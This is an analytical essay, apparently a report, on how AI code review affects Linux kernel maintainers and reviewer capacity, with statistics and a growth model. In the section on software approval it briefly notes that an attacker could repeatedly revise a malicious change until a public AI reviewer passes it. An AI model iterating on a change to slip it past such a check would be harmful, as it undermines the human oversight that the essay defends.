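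The proportion of changes reviewed by someone outside the author's company also fell by 2%. Kicinski's main concern about AI reviews was that they might discourage people from taking part, and Kicinski hoped they weren't the reason for the fall. The cycle included the winter holidays, and networking accepted 20.9% fewer changes than in the previous cycle, so a small fall proves little. The share then dropped to its record low in version 7.1. Reviewers may have started leaving reviews to AI, or they may have been unable to keep up with more submissions.

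If people are leaving review to AI tools, the kernel could lose future reviewers as well as current ones. Contributors earn trust partly by finding bugs in other people's changes, and beginners have fewer chances to do that when an AI tool has already reported the easy bugs.

The 7.1 report describes a much heavier burden on maintainers. Sashiko seemed better at finding bugs than the networking bot, but most of the bugs it found were unrelated to the submitted change and already in the surrounding code, which the networking bot was designed to leave alone. Sashiko also phrased uncertain findings as questions. Kicinski's estimate that maintainers spent about half their time disproving AI reviews dates from this cycle.

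Even a tool that is usually right can waste time if its comments are hard to check. Suppose maintainers receive 100 AI reviews, of which 87 are useful, and take ten minutes to check each one. Each useful review then has to save them about eleven and a half minutes to make up for the time spent checking. If checking takes two minutes, each useful review only has to save them about two and a half. A comment that lists the exact steps leading to a crash is therefore worth much more than a vague question about locking, even when both point to a real bug.

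Reports of old bugs create further work, because someone has to fix each bug and someone else has to review the fix. According to *Networking deletions for 7.1*, Sashiko's developers planned to remove duplicates and sort existing bugs by subsystem, so that maintainers would see a limited list for their own code. One participant worried that bugs would stay on such a list forever, whereas a contributor already working on the file might fix them. Another developer wondered whether the model could also write the fixes, and someone guessed in reply that fewer than half the issues were simple enough.

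By August, AI review was helping to make the Linux kernel's trial releases unusually large. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* reports that Torvalds traced many of the fixes to AI tools. It says people write these fixes, but in *Summer vacations and "Won't Fix" bugs* (2026), the BPF maintainers described receiving many patches in which an AI tool had found the supposed bug and written the fix, and a person had submitted it "without much thinking". Three out of four of these patches were wrong. At half an hour per patch, maintainers would spend two hours for every correct one.

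Many correct AI-generated fixes may not matter much. Phoronix's *Linux 7.3 Network Changes Merged But Developers "Completely Overwhelmed" Due To AI/LLMs* describes many of the AI-generated networking fixes in version 7.3 as not so important.

Some companies give a more favourable account of AI review. Todoist, which makes a to-do list app, built an AI reviewer after its engineers no longer had enough time to review the growing number of code changes. Prasad (2026), in *State-of-the-art code reviews for less than $2*, reports that the tool now performs about 4,500 reviews a month and calls it critical to the company's work. The figures cover the number and price of reviews but don't show how many hours engineers saved.

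They do show how little machine review can cost. At $2 each, reviewing the 150 patches that reach the networking list on an average working day would cost $300. Kernel reviews may cost several times more, since Sashiko makes eleven passes and reads a lot of surrounding code. But if people spent ten minutes checking each review, a day's patches would take 25 hours of their combined time, which would cost far more than the computing.

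Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) examined human review of 77,949 merged changes in 261 repositories, comparing the same repositories in 2019, 2022 and 2026. In 2026, 62% of approvals contained no words, up 8.5 percentage points from 2022. That share had changed little between 2019 and 2022. The typical change had grown from 85 lines to 124, and the busiest reviewers were handling 47% more code. Changes of more than 1,000 lines got about a quarter as much attention per line as medium-sized ones.

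Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes people about a change before they approve it, so it benefits from showing that reviewers are careless. A reviewer may also read a change carefully and approve it without comment, as Rostedt believed Hiramatsu did when he gave bare tags. The growth in workload is more convincing, but the study doesn't separate projects with AI reviewers from those without, so it can't show whether AI review helped. A project could test this by giving AI reviews to a random half of its submissions and comparing how long people spend on each half, including later repairs.

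So far, AI review has probably improved the networking code without freeing its maintainers' time. They still called themselves "completely overwhelmed" in August, after Meta had provided the extra models. Even if better tools eventually cut review time, each cut raises capacity only once, while submissions can keep growing.

### Filtering, first-pass review and approval

How much human time software can save depends on what a project lets it decide:

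| Role | What the software decides | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Whether a change may take up a person's time | Review the changes that pass |
| First-pass review | Nothing, because its comments are only advice | Read the comments and the change, then decide |
| Approval | Whether a change meets a review requirement | Check afterwards, if at all |

Filtering saves the most time on bad changes because nobody on the project has to read them. The BPF maintainers want contributors to do some of this filtering themselves by asking a second AI model whether a supposed bug needs fixing. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) tried a more ambitious approach in October, having Claude identify the strongest reviewers on an open-source team. The aim was to build an automatic check that a change must pass before its author can ask for human review.

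Cate also calls code review "subjective work presented with the illusion of objectivity", so a gate that imitates a team's best reviewers may copy their personal tastes as well as their skill. It may also turn away a good newcomer without the project ever learning what it had lost. Posch reports that kernel maintainers are dropping the requirement to add an Assisted-by tag, so a filter for the kernel can't rely on labels to identify AI-written changes.

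First-pass review is safer but saves less reviewer time, because a person still reads every change. It increases capacity only if the AI review lets that person read faster, as kernel maintainers do when a reviewer they trust has given a tag. A clean AI report is a weaker reason to read faster. Sashiko is open source and contributors can run it themselves, so a careful author will already have fixed everything it can find. The remaining faults are the kind it tends to miss, so they need a human reader's full attention.

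Once AI reviews were deep and covered most changes, Anthropic's Claude Code team went further and began looking for the least human review time that didn't increase reverts or incidents (Wang et al., 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). The person who merges a change remains responsible for it, under the principle "You land it, you own it". Finding that minimum is easier for a product that one company runs and can repair quickly. A kernel bug may stay hidden for years, so a project that cut human review too far might not see the damage until long afterward.

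### Only a person can give a Reviewed-by tag

In May 2026 Krzysztof Kozlowski proposed stating in the kernel's guide for contributors that only a "person with known identity" can offer a Reviewed-by tag. Kozlowski argued that the guide already implied this, because the word "reviewer" normally means a person, the Reviewer's Statement of Oversight uses the first person, and only a person can state an opinion. Kozlowski also argued that a tool can't take responsibility for a review.

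The tag's wording shows what developers had in mind when they defined it in 2007, but not what the rule should be today. Responsibility is a better reason to reserve the tag for people. A human reviewer can answer questions about the code later and will lose other developers' trust after a careless review. Maintainers can stop using a bad AI tool, but the risk of losing their trust won't make it read more carefully.

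Developers can test an AI reviewer on 1,000 known bugs and learn more about its reliability than they will ever know about most human reviewers. Those test results would justify a separate label giving the tool's name and version, but not a Reviewed-by tag, because maintainers also use that tag to know whom to ask when something goes wrong.

Kozlowski recorded no objections on the mailing list. The words "with known identity" came from David Hildenbrand and appeared only in the second version of the proposal. Kozlowski kept the tags that supporters, including Greg Kroah-Hartman and Mark Brown, had given the first version, assuming the addition was in the same spirit. The next day, Chehab (2026) added another tag in *Clarify that "reviewer" is a person*, commenting "Makes sense to me". The kernel's documentation log lists the amendment under 25 May, five days after Kozlowski posted the second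 version, and the amendment is now part of the guide.

The rule doesn't stop anyone from using AI to review a change. Sashiko can still comment, and a person can still ask a model for help before giving a tag. Maintainers can't easily catch someone who pastes in a model's findings and adds a tag without reading the code. But that person has vouched for a review they didn't do, and other developers know whom to hold responsible.

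### Can software approve a change?

Chromium allows automated approval only through its Rubber Stamper bot, which cannot approve on an owner's behalf. The bot makes narrow checks with predictable answers, whereas a language model may give a different answer each time. An attacker could also test a malicious change on a public AI reviewer and keep revising it until it passed. Chromium's requirement for two humans protects against this, provided both of them read the code.

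Apache gives its roles to individuals who sign a licence agreement, so software can't become a committer or vote on a release. But under commit-then-review, a committer can merge a change solely because an AI tool found nothing wrong, which in effect leaves the decision to the tool. Apache's main protection against this is again its choice of committers.

The kernel may hand over to AI models some of the work that follows a human review. In the August message, Kicinski suggested letting them track submissions, handle common complaints about procedure, edit change descriptions, and "maybe" apply changes that already had Reviewed-by tags from trusted people. A commenter in the social.kernel.org thread objected that the xz backdoor had shown the danger of blindly trusting someone because they were known.

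That objection is reasonable, because Kicinski's last suggestion would change what a tag does. A tag is now advice to a maintainer, who can notice that the reviewer was in a hurry or looked at only part of the change. If software applied every change with a trusted person's tag, the tag would become an approval, and the kernel project would need to choose its trusted reviewers as carefully as Apache chooses committers.

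It would also remove the bottleneck at the subsystem maintainer, who in the earlier example could accept at most 120 changes a week even when trusted reviewers had already read them all. If software applied those changes, the limit would depend on how many trusted reviewers the subsystem had and how many hours they gave.

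## Whether the reviewer pool can grow as fast as AI output

A project keeps up with its contributors only if its review capacity grows as fast as the work they send. The Linux kernel's statistics let us compare the two.

### How fast the kernel's workload is growing

Jonathan Corbet counts the changes and developers in each kernel release for LWN. For version 6.9, he found 2,028 developers, 285 of them first-time contributors (*Some 6.9 development statistics*, Corbet, 2024). The next three rows of the table use *Development statistics for the 6.15 kernel* (Corbet, 2025), *Development statistics for 6.17* (Corbet, 2025), and the 2026 report on version 7.0. BayLibre, an engineering company that works on the kernel, published the totals for 7.2, and the journalist Vaughan-Nichols published those for 7.3.

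| Version | Released | Accepted changes | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | May 2024 | About 14,500 | 2,028 |
| 6.15 | May 2025 | 14,612 | 2,068 |
| 6.17 | September 2025 | 13,089 | 2,038 |
| 7.0 | April 2026 | 14,251 | 2,362 |
| 7.2 | August 2026 | 16,418 | 2,652 |
| 7.3 | October 2026 | 18,765 | 3,021 |

Each of these cycles lasted about nine weeks. The number of changes in 6.9 is estimated from the shares Corbet gives for individual companies.

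The number of accepted changes barely moved for almost two years, although more people were writing them. The number of newcomers rose from 285 in version 6.9 to 489 in 7.0, and Bootlin said the increase continued in 7.1. Then, in the six months between 7.0 and 7.3, accepted changes rose by 32%. At that pace, they would grow by 70% a year and double in about 16 months. Since 6.15, growth has averaged about 20% a year. These rates aren't forecasts, but they provide a fast case and a slow case for testing whether the reviewer pool can keep up.

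Version 7.4 may be larger again. Its merge window closed on 1 November with 19,671 commits, against 16,267 for 7.3 (Rudra, 2026, *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge*). These counts appear to include merge commits, which record the joining of two lines of work, so they are higher than the table's figures for the same versions would be. In April, Torvalds still called the 7.1 merge window "fairly normal" in *Linux 7.1-rc1*, with about 13,000 changes and another thousand merge commits.

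Torvalds thinks AI tools are the main reason for the surge. Developers also expect 7.4 to be the next version with long-term support, which Torvalds thinks may have contributed slightly. The first release candidate, or trial version, was the largest ever, but about a third of the patch was AMD graphics header files, which Torvalds told people to ignore. The line count therefore overstates the extra work for reviewers.

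### What merged changes leave out

Counts of merged changes tend to understate the demand for review, because a change normally has to pass review before it is merged. Suppose a project receives 100 changes a week and accepts 70. A year later it receives 200 and accepts 80, because its reviewers have no more time than before. Merged changes have risen by 14%, but submissions have doubled. Something like this happened in networking during the 7.1 cycle, when mailing-list traffic grew much faster than accepted changes.

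Bug reports also take up reviewers' time but aren't included in the count. According to Tom's Hardware, Willy Tarreau, a long-standing kernel maintainer, said in March 2026 that the kernel's security mailing list received five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. That is a 12- to 35-fold increase, or a doubling every five to seven months. Most of the reports were sound, but many researchers use similar tools and find the same bugs. Duplicates take less time than new bugs, so the work has probably grown more slowly than the number of reports.

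Torvalds wants people who find bugs with AI to send a patch as well. This saves a maintainer from writing the fix, but someone still has to review the patch.

### Why AI tags can't measure AI output

Assisted-by tags could have shown how much of the kernel's new code came from AI, but authors didn't use them consistently. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* reports that the guide asking for these tags came out with version 7.0, without a commitment to enforce it.

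Corbet found the tag on 31 changes in 7.0 and on 105 of the more than 12,000 changes waiting for the next version. By version 7.2, roughly 5% of changes had the tag, according to an LWN count reported by the news site OMG! Ubuntu (2026). That would be about 820 changes, 26 times as many as in 7.0. Kernel developers are unlikely to have increased their use of AI that much in four months, so much of the rise probably came from more people following the new rule. Lorenzo Stoakes estimated that AI had written half of what he saw in review.

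In July 2026, kernel developers debated the rule in a mailing-list thread on simplifying attribution. One argued that they couldn't enforce it, because an author can deny having used AI and nobody can prove otherwise. The rule would therefore put authors who disclose AI use at a disadvantage and give them a reason to stop disclosing it. Another replied that maintainers who suspect an author of hiding AI use will trust that author less and hold their work to a higher standard.

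At their summit in Prague on 8 October, Linux maintainers agreed to drop the requirement to declare AI-generated code, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). That headline overstates the change, since LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post critical of the decision, quotes LWN's report that maintainers still want to know how an author created a patch. They suggested that authors explain this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Eight days after the summit, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still called the change a proposal.

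A cover letter doesn't normally become part of the Git history, so anyone who wants to count AI-assisted changes has to search the mailing lists, and will still miss those whose authors don't mention AI. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, has the same problem. A developer pointed out in the kernel discussion that it requires authors to disclose AI help but forbids AI tags in commits.

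To plan review capacity, a project mainly needs to know how many changes are arriving and how long each one takes to review. The missing figure matters less, because someone has to review a change whether a person or an AI tool wrote it.

### Is the tide turning?

BPF's maintainer, Alexei Starovoitov, reported that fixes there had begun to outpace new bug reports. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026), Torvalds took this on 8 November 2026 as a sign that "we *may* be starting to see the tide starting to turn", though not yet in most of the kernel.

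One reason for optimism is that the kernel contains a limited number of old bugs. Tarreau suspected in March that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were creating them, and hoped the reports were clearing a long backlog. In *Significant raise of reports*, a reader's comment on LWN, rgmoore (2026) agreed but added that developers would have to examine new code just as closely before merging it. There were plenty of old bugs to find. In *Some 6.16 development statistics*, Corbet (2025) reported fixes for bugs from almost every release of the previous 20 years.

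Reviewers can have more work even while a backlog shrinks. Suppose an area receives 50 bug reports a week and its developers go from 40 fixes a week to 60. The backlog now shrinks by ten bugs a week, but reviewers have 50% more fixes to check. Their work eases only when the backlog is gone and fixes drop to 50 a week, matching new reports.

The load across the kernel showed little sign of easing in the weeks after Torvalds's remark. Release candidates normally get smaller as a version nears completion, but González (2026) reported in *Linus Torvalds anuncia el lanzamiento de Linux 7.4-rc4* on 23 November that Torvalds had called the fourth one for 7.4 enormous. A week later, González (2026) described another flood of fixes in *Linus Torvalds lanza Linux 7.4-rc5 con una avalancha de correcciones*.

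The backlog argument also covers only bug fixes. AI tools can keep producing new features after developers have fixed the old bugs, and those features bring new bugs. The argument is a good reason to doubt that growth of 70% a year will last, but not to expect submissions to return to their earlier level.

### How fast review is growing

Lists of trusted reviewers are a poor measure of growth because they include people who review little or nothing. The Apache Software Foundation's 10,225 committers joined over about 27 years, an average of about 380 a year. Even if the foundation now adds people at twice that rate, its list grows by about 7% a year, and the number of active committers may grow more slowly.

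The kernel's Reviewed-by tags are a better guide because they record work that people say they have done. Corbet lists each leading reviewer's tag count and share of the total, which together imply about 9,000 tags in version 6.9 and 10,200 in 7.0. That is an increase of 13% in 23 months, or about 7% a year. The 14 busiest reviewers gave about a fifth of the tags in each version, so the increase didn't come only from a few people doing more.

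Review tags may have grown faster than actual review if more people began tagging changes they would have read anyway. But until April 2026, recorded review at least kept pace with the number of accepted changes, which stayed almost flat.

Maintainers accepted 32% more changes in version 7.3 than in 7.0. The reviewer pool is unlikely to have grown by a third in six months, so they probably worked longer, spent less time on each change or relied more on AI review. Existing reviewers can handle more changes for a while, as Kicinski and Horman did in networking, but lasting growth requires more reviewers or less human work per change.

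### A model of the reviewer pool

A reviewer pool grows a little like a population, because existing reviewers find, train and approve new ones. Suppose each reviewer brings in *g* future reviewers a year. These people take *T* years to gain the role, and a share *d* of the pool leaves each year. If *R*(*t*) is the number of trusted reviewers at time *t*, then

yearly growth = *g* × *R*(*t* − *T*) − *d* × *R*(*t*)

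The model uses *R*(*t* − *T*) because the people who become reviewers today started *T* years ago, when a growing project had fewer reviewers to bring them in. If the pool grows at a steady rate *r*, its size then was exp(−*rT*) times its size today. Dividing both sides by *R*(*t*) gives

*r* = *g* × exp(−*rT*) − *d*

For example, if *g* = 0.3, *T* = 1 year and *d* = 0.1, then *r* ≈ 0.157. A project with 100 reviewers today had about 85.5 a year ago. Those reviewers brought in 0.3 × 85.5, or about 25.7, new reviewers a year, and ten leave each year, so the pool is growing by about 15.7 a year. At that rate, it doubles in 0.693 ÷ 0.157, or about 4.4 years.

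The next table shows what happens when each input changes. These inputs are also illustrative.

| Promotion rate, *g* | Delay, *T* | Attrition, *d* | Growth rate, *r* | Pool doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 year | 10% | 0.157 | 4.4 years |
| 0.3 | None | 10% | 0.200 | 3.5 years |
| 0.3 | 1 year | 5% | 0.197 | 3.5 years |
| 0.3 | 1 year | 20% | 0.078 | 8.9 years |
| 0.6 | 1 year | 10% | 0.331 | 2.1 years |
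| 1.6 | 1 year | 10% | 0.697 | 1 year |

Halving reviewer attrition helps about as much as removing the delay before promotion, so a project may be able to make a similar gain without trusting anyone sooner. Doubling the promotion rate helps much more than either.

For the reviewer pool to double every year with a one-year delay, each reviewer has to produce about 1.6 new reviewers a year. With a six-month delay, the number falls to 1.1, which is still very high.

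### Running the model with the kernel's figures

The growth in Reviewed-by tags can replace the invented promotion rate. Growth of 7% a year corresponds to *r* ≈ 0.066. With a one-year delay and 10% attrition,

*g* = (0.066 + 0.1) × exp(0.066) ≈ 0.18

This means every 100 reviewers bring in about 18 new ones a year. The estimate is rough because it assumes the average reviewer gives as many tags as before, and because the attrition rate is based on a handful of very active people. The promotion rate is about 0.12 if attrition is 5%, and about 0.28 if it is 20%. A one-year delay is at the upper end of the typical wait for commit rights.

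At a rate of 0.18, the pool takes about ten years to double. These are the promotion rates it would need to grow faster:

| Yearly growth in work | Promotion rate needed | Compared with 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (slow case) | 0.34 | About 2 times |
| 70% (fast case) | 1.07 | About 6 times |
| 100% | 1.6 | About 9 times |

Doubling the promotion rate would be difficult but plausible. The kernel would need 34 new reviewers a year for every 100 it already had, and Beam greatly increased its invitations just by discussing candidates regularly. The fast case would be much harder because it requires a promotion rate of 1.07. If a project promotes 2% of its newcomers, about 54 would have to arrive each year for every existing reviewer.

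If the reviewer pool keeps growing by only 7% a year, a project that can just keep up with its reviews today will be able to handle 89% of them after one year in the slow case and 71% after three. In the fast case, it will be able to handle 63% after one year and 40% after two. These figures assume that each change still takes as much human time to review.

### Training takes time from review

The model leaves out the time that existing reviewers often have to spend training newcomers. If a reviewer gives *h* hours a year and trains *g* successful recruits a year, at *m* hours per recruit, *h* − *g* × *m* hours remain for review.

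Suppose each new reviewer costs 320 hours of training, as in the earlier mentoring example, and existing reviewers give about 290 hours a year each, the average in the invented project. Training would take up the following share of their time:

| Promotion rate | Training hours per reviewer per year | Share of reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 58 | 20% |
| 0.34 | 109 | 37% |
| 1.07 | 342 | 118% |

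At the promotion rate needed for the fast case, training would leave reviewers no time to review. Even if the project only raised the rate from 0.18 to 0.34, for about three years it would supply less review than if it had changed nothing, because the extra training starts immediately and the extra reviewers arrive a year later.

Reducing the time reviewers spend on training changes the result greatly. If a candidate needs only two hours of an owner's time, as in the earlier example of Chromium's shadow reviews, even a promotion rate of 1.07 takes each reviewer about two hours a year. But those candidates already know the code, and shorter training doesn't increase their number.

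### Halving review time helps once

Suppose better AI review cuts the human time per change from 30 minutes to 15, so the same reviewers can handle twice as many changes. If submissions double every 16 months and the pool stays the same size, reviewers will be as busy after 16 months as they were before the improvement. To keep up with the next doubling, the project would have to halve the time again, to seven and a half minutes.

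A growing pool slows this down. With 7% more capacity each year, human time per change has to fall by 11% a year in the slow case and 37% in the fast case:

| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow case | 30 minutes | 27 minutes | 24 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Fast case | 30 minutes | 19 minutes | 12 minutes | 3 minutes |

The slow case looks achievable if AI review starts to save maintainers more time than it takes, which it hadn't clearly done in networking by late 2026. In the fast case, a human reviewer would soon have only a few minutes to read each change, judge its design and decide whether it belongs in the project. That might be enough time to review a one-line fix, but it is hardly enough for a new file system.

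### More newcomers

AI tools may also bring in more people who could become reviewers. Version 7.0 of the kernel had 72% more first-time contributors than 6.9. If the project promoted the same share of newcomers as before, its promotion rate would rise from 0.18 to about 0.3, and the pool would grow by 17% a year, almost enough to keep up in the slow case.

The number of Linux kernel developers has grown quickly before. Linux Magazine's *Kernel Statistics* reports that it rose from 389 in version 2.6.11 to 1,150 in 2.6.30, over about four years. That is roughly 30% a year, although the figures cover contributors rather than trusted reviewers.

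Many newcomers don't stay long enough to help with review. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, followed 5,424 people whose first changes went into the 5.x kernels, released between 2019 and 2022. Of these, 36% never contributed to another release, and just under 20% contributed to at least one release in 2025. If 20% of newcomers still stay that long, the kernel will keep about 98 of the 489 from version 7.0, compared with 57 of the 285 from version 6.9. That would be a gain, but AI may have made it easier to send one patch without making people more likely to stay.

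Reviewers would also have to handle the newcomers' changes for about a year before the newcomers could help them. At both Node.js and Terraform, a person's chance of promotion fell as the number of developers grew, so a 72% increase in newcomers may produce a smaller increase in reviewers.

### Paying people to review

Paying existing reviewers for more hours works faster than promoting new ones, since the project already trusts them. If companies paid the invented project's sixteen least active reviewers to give 20 hours a week instead of 2, weekly capacity would rise 3.6-fold, from 112 hours to 400. With no other growth, that would be enough for about seven years in the slow case but less than two and a half years in the fast case. Employers could also pay for full-time reviewing, but they would eventually run out of trusted people to pay.

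Companies already pay for a lot of this work. According to Corbet's figures for version 6.19, maintainers at Meta supplied 11.8% of the Signed-off-by lines on other people's changes, while the company's developers wrote only 2.6% of the changes. But Kicinski supplied 991 of Meta's 1,544 sign-offs, so his resignation could remove most of the company's contribution.

Paid reviewing would help most if the companies that send the most changes also paid for the time needed to review them. Review capacity would then grow with submissions instead of depending on volunteers' spare time. But reviewers whose employers sell the product or hardware the code is for have a reason to approve it, so the project would still want a second review from someone outside the company.

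### Giving people authority over less code

A person can learn one driver faster than a whole subsystem, so narrower roles should shorten the promotion delay and let more people qualify. If narrower roles cut the delay to six months and doubled the promotion rate to 0.36, the pool would grow by about 25% a year, which is enough to keep pace with AI output in the slow case.

Some of the new capacity would go unused, because narrow specialists can't cover for one another. The project would also need more people with the power to accept changes. In Linux 6.19, Kicinski and Mark Brown together supplied almost 15% of maintainers' sign-offs, and hundreds of new driver reviewers would leave them with even more changes to accept.

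### Limiting submissions

A project can also control how much work arrives, which, unlike promoting reviewers, takes effect immediately. In May 2026 Torvalds complained about trivial, badly timed changes late in the 7.1 cycle, some of which came from AI-assisted reviews, according to Tech Newsday's *Linus Torvalds pushes back as AI-driven code submissions flood Linux kernel* (2026). A maintainer can postpone such changes until the next merge window, but the work still has to be done then.

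Other limits make contributors do more of the work themselves. People who report security bugs to the kernel have to include a reproducer (a test that triggers the bug) and verify that it works. This rules out many invented bugs before maintainers spend time on them. A project could similarly let each newcomer have only one change under review at a time, so someone whose AI tool writes 20 patches in an afternoon would have to choose the best one.

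Of the responses discussed here, only limits can keep pace with any growth in AI output, because a project can set them to match its review capacity. However, they leave some real bugs unfixed and turn away people who might have become reviewers. Ladybird went furthest by refusing all code from outsiders, which protects its reviewers' time but closes the usual route to earning trust. A cap on each person's open changes does less damage because newcomers can still build a record, though someone could get around it by opening several accounts.

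### Leaving more changes to machines

People may not need to review every change. In version 7.2, the developer Uwe Kleine-König converted tables in 87 drivers to a safer format. According to BayLibre, 85 of the conversions did not change how the drivers behaved. An automatic tool could often confirm this by comparing the compiled code before and after. If people reviewed only the other two, they would have 98% less to read in that batch.

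Such clean-ups are easier to check than most changes. In October 2026, Torvalds posted ten patches to speed up reading a file when many processors read it at once. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the implementation and tests and reviewed the code under Torvalds's direction, according to Slashdot. Other developers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two tasks run with unlucky timing. The change needed more human reviewers even though an expert had directed the work and it had tests and an AI review.

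Reducing the share of changes that people review has the same limit as reviewing them faster. Reviewing half of all changes instead of every one offsets one doubling of submissions. In the fast case, if each review takes 30 minutes and the reviewer pool grows by 7% a year, people could review 63% of changes after one year and about 10% after five. In the slow case, they could review 56% after five years.

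Some of the remaining changes would be mechanical edits that need no human judgement. If the number of such edits doesn't grow fast enough to account for all the remaining changes, the project will have to let software approve changes that people would once have wanted to read, or accept fewer of them.
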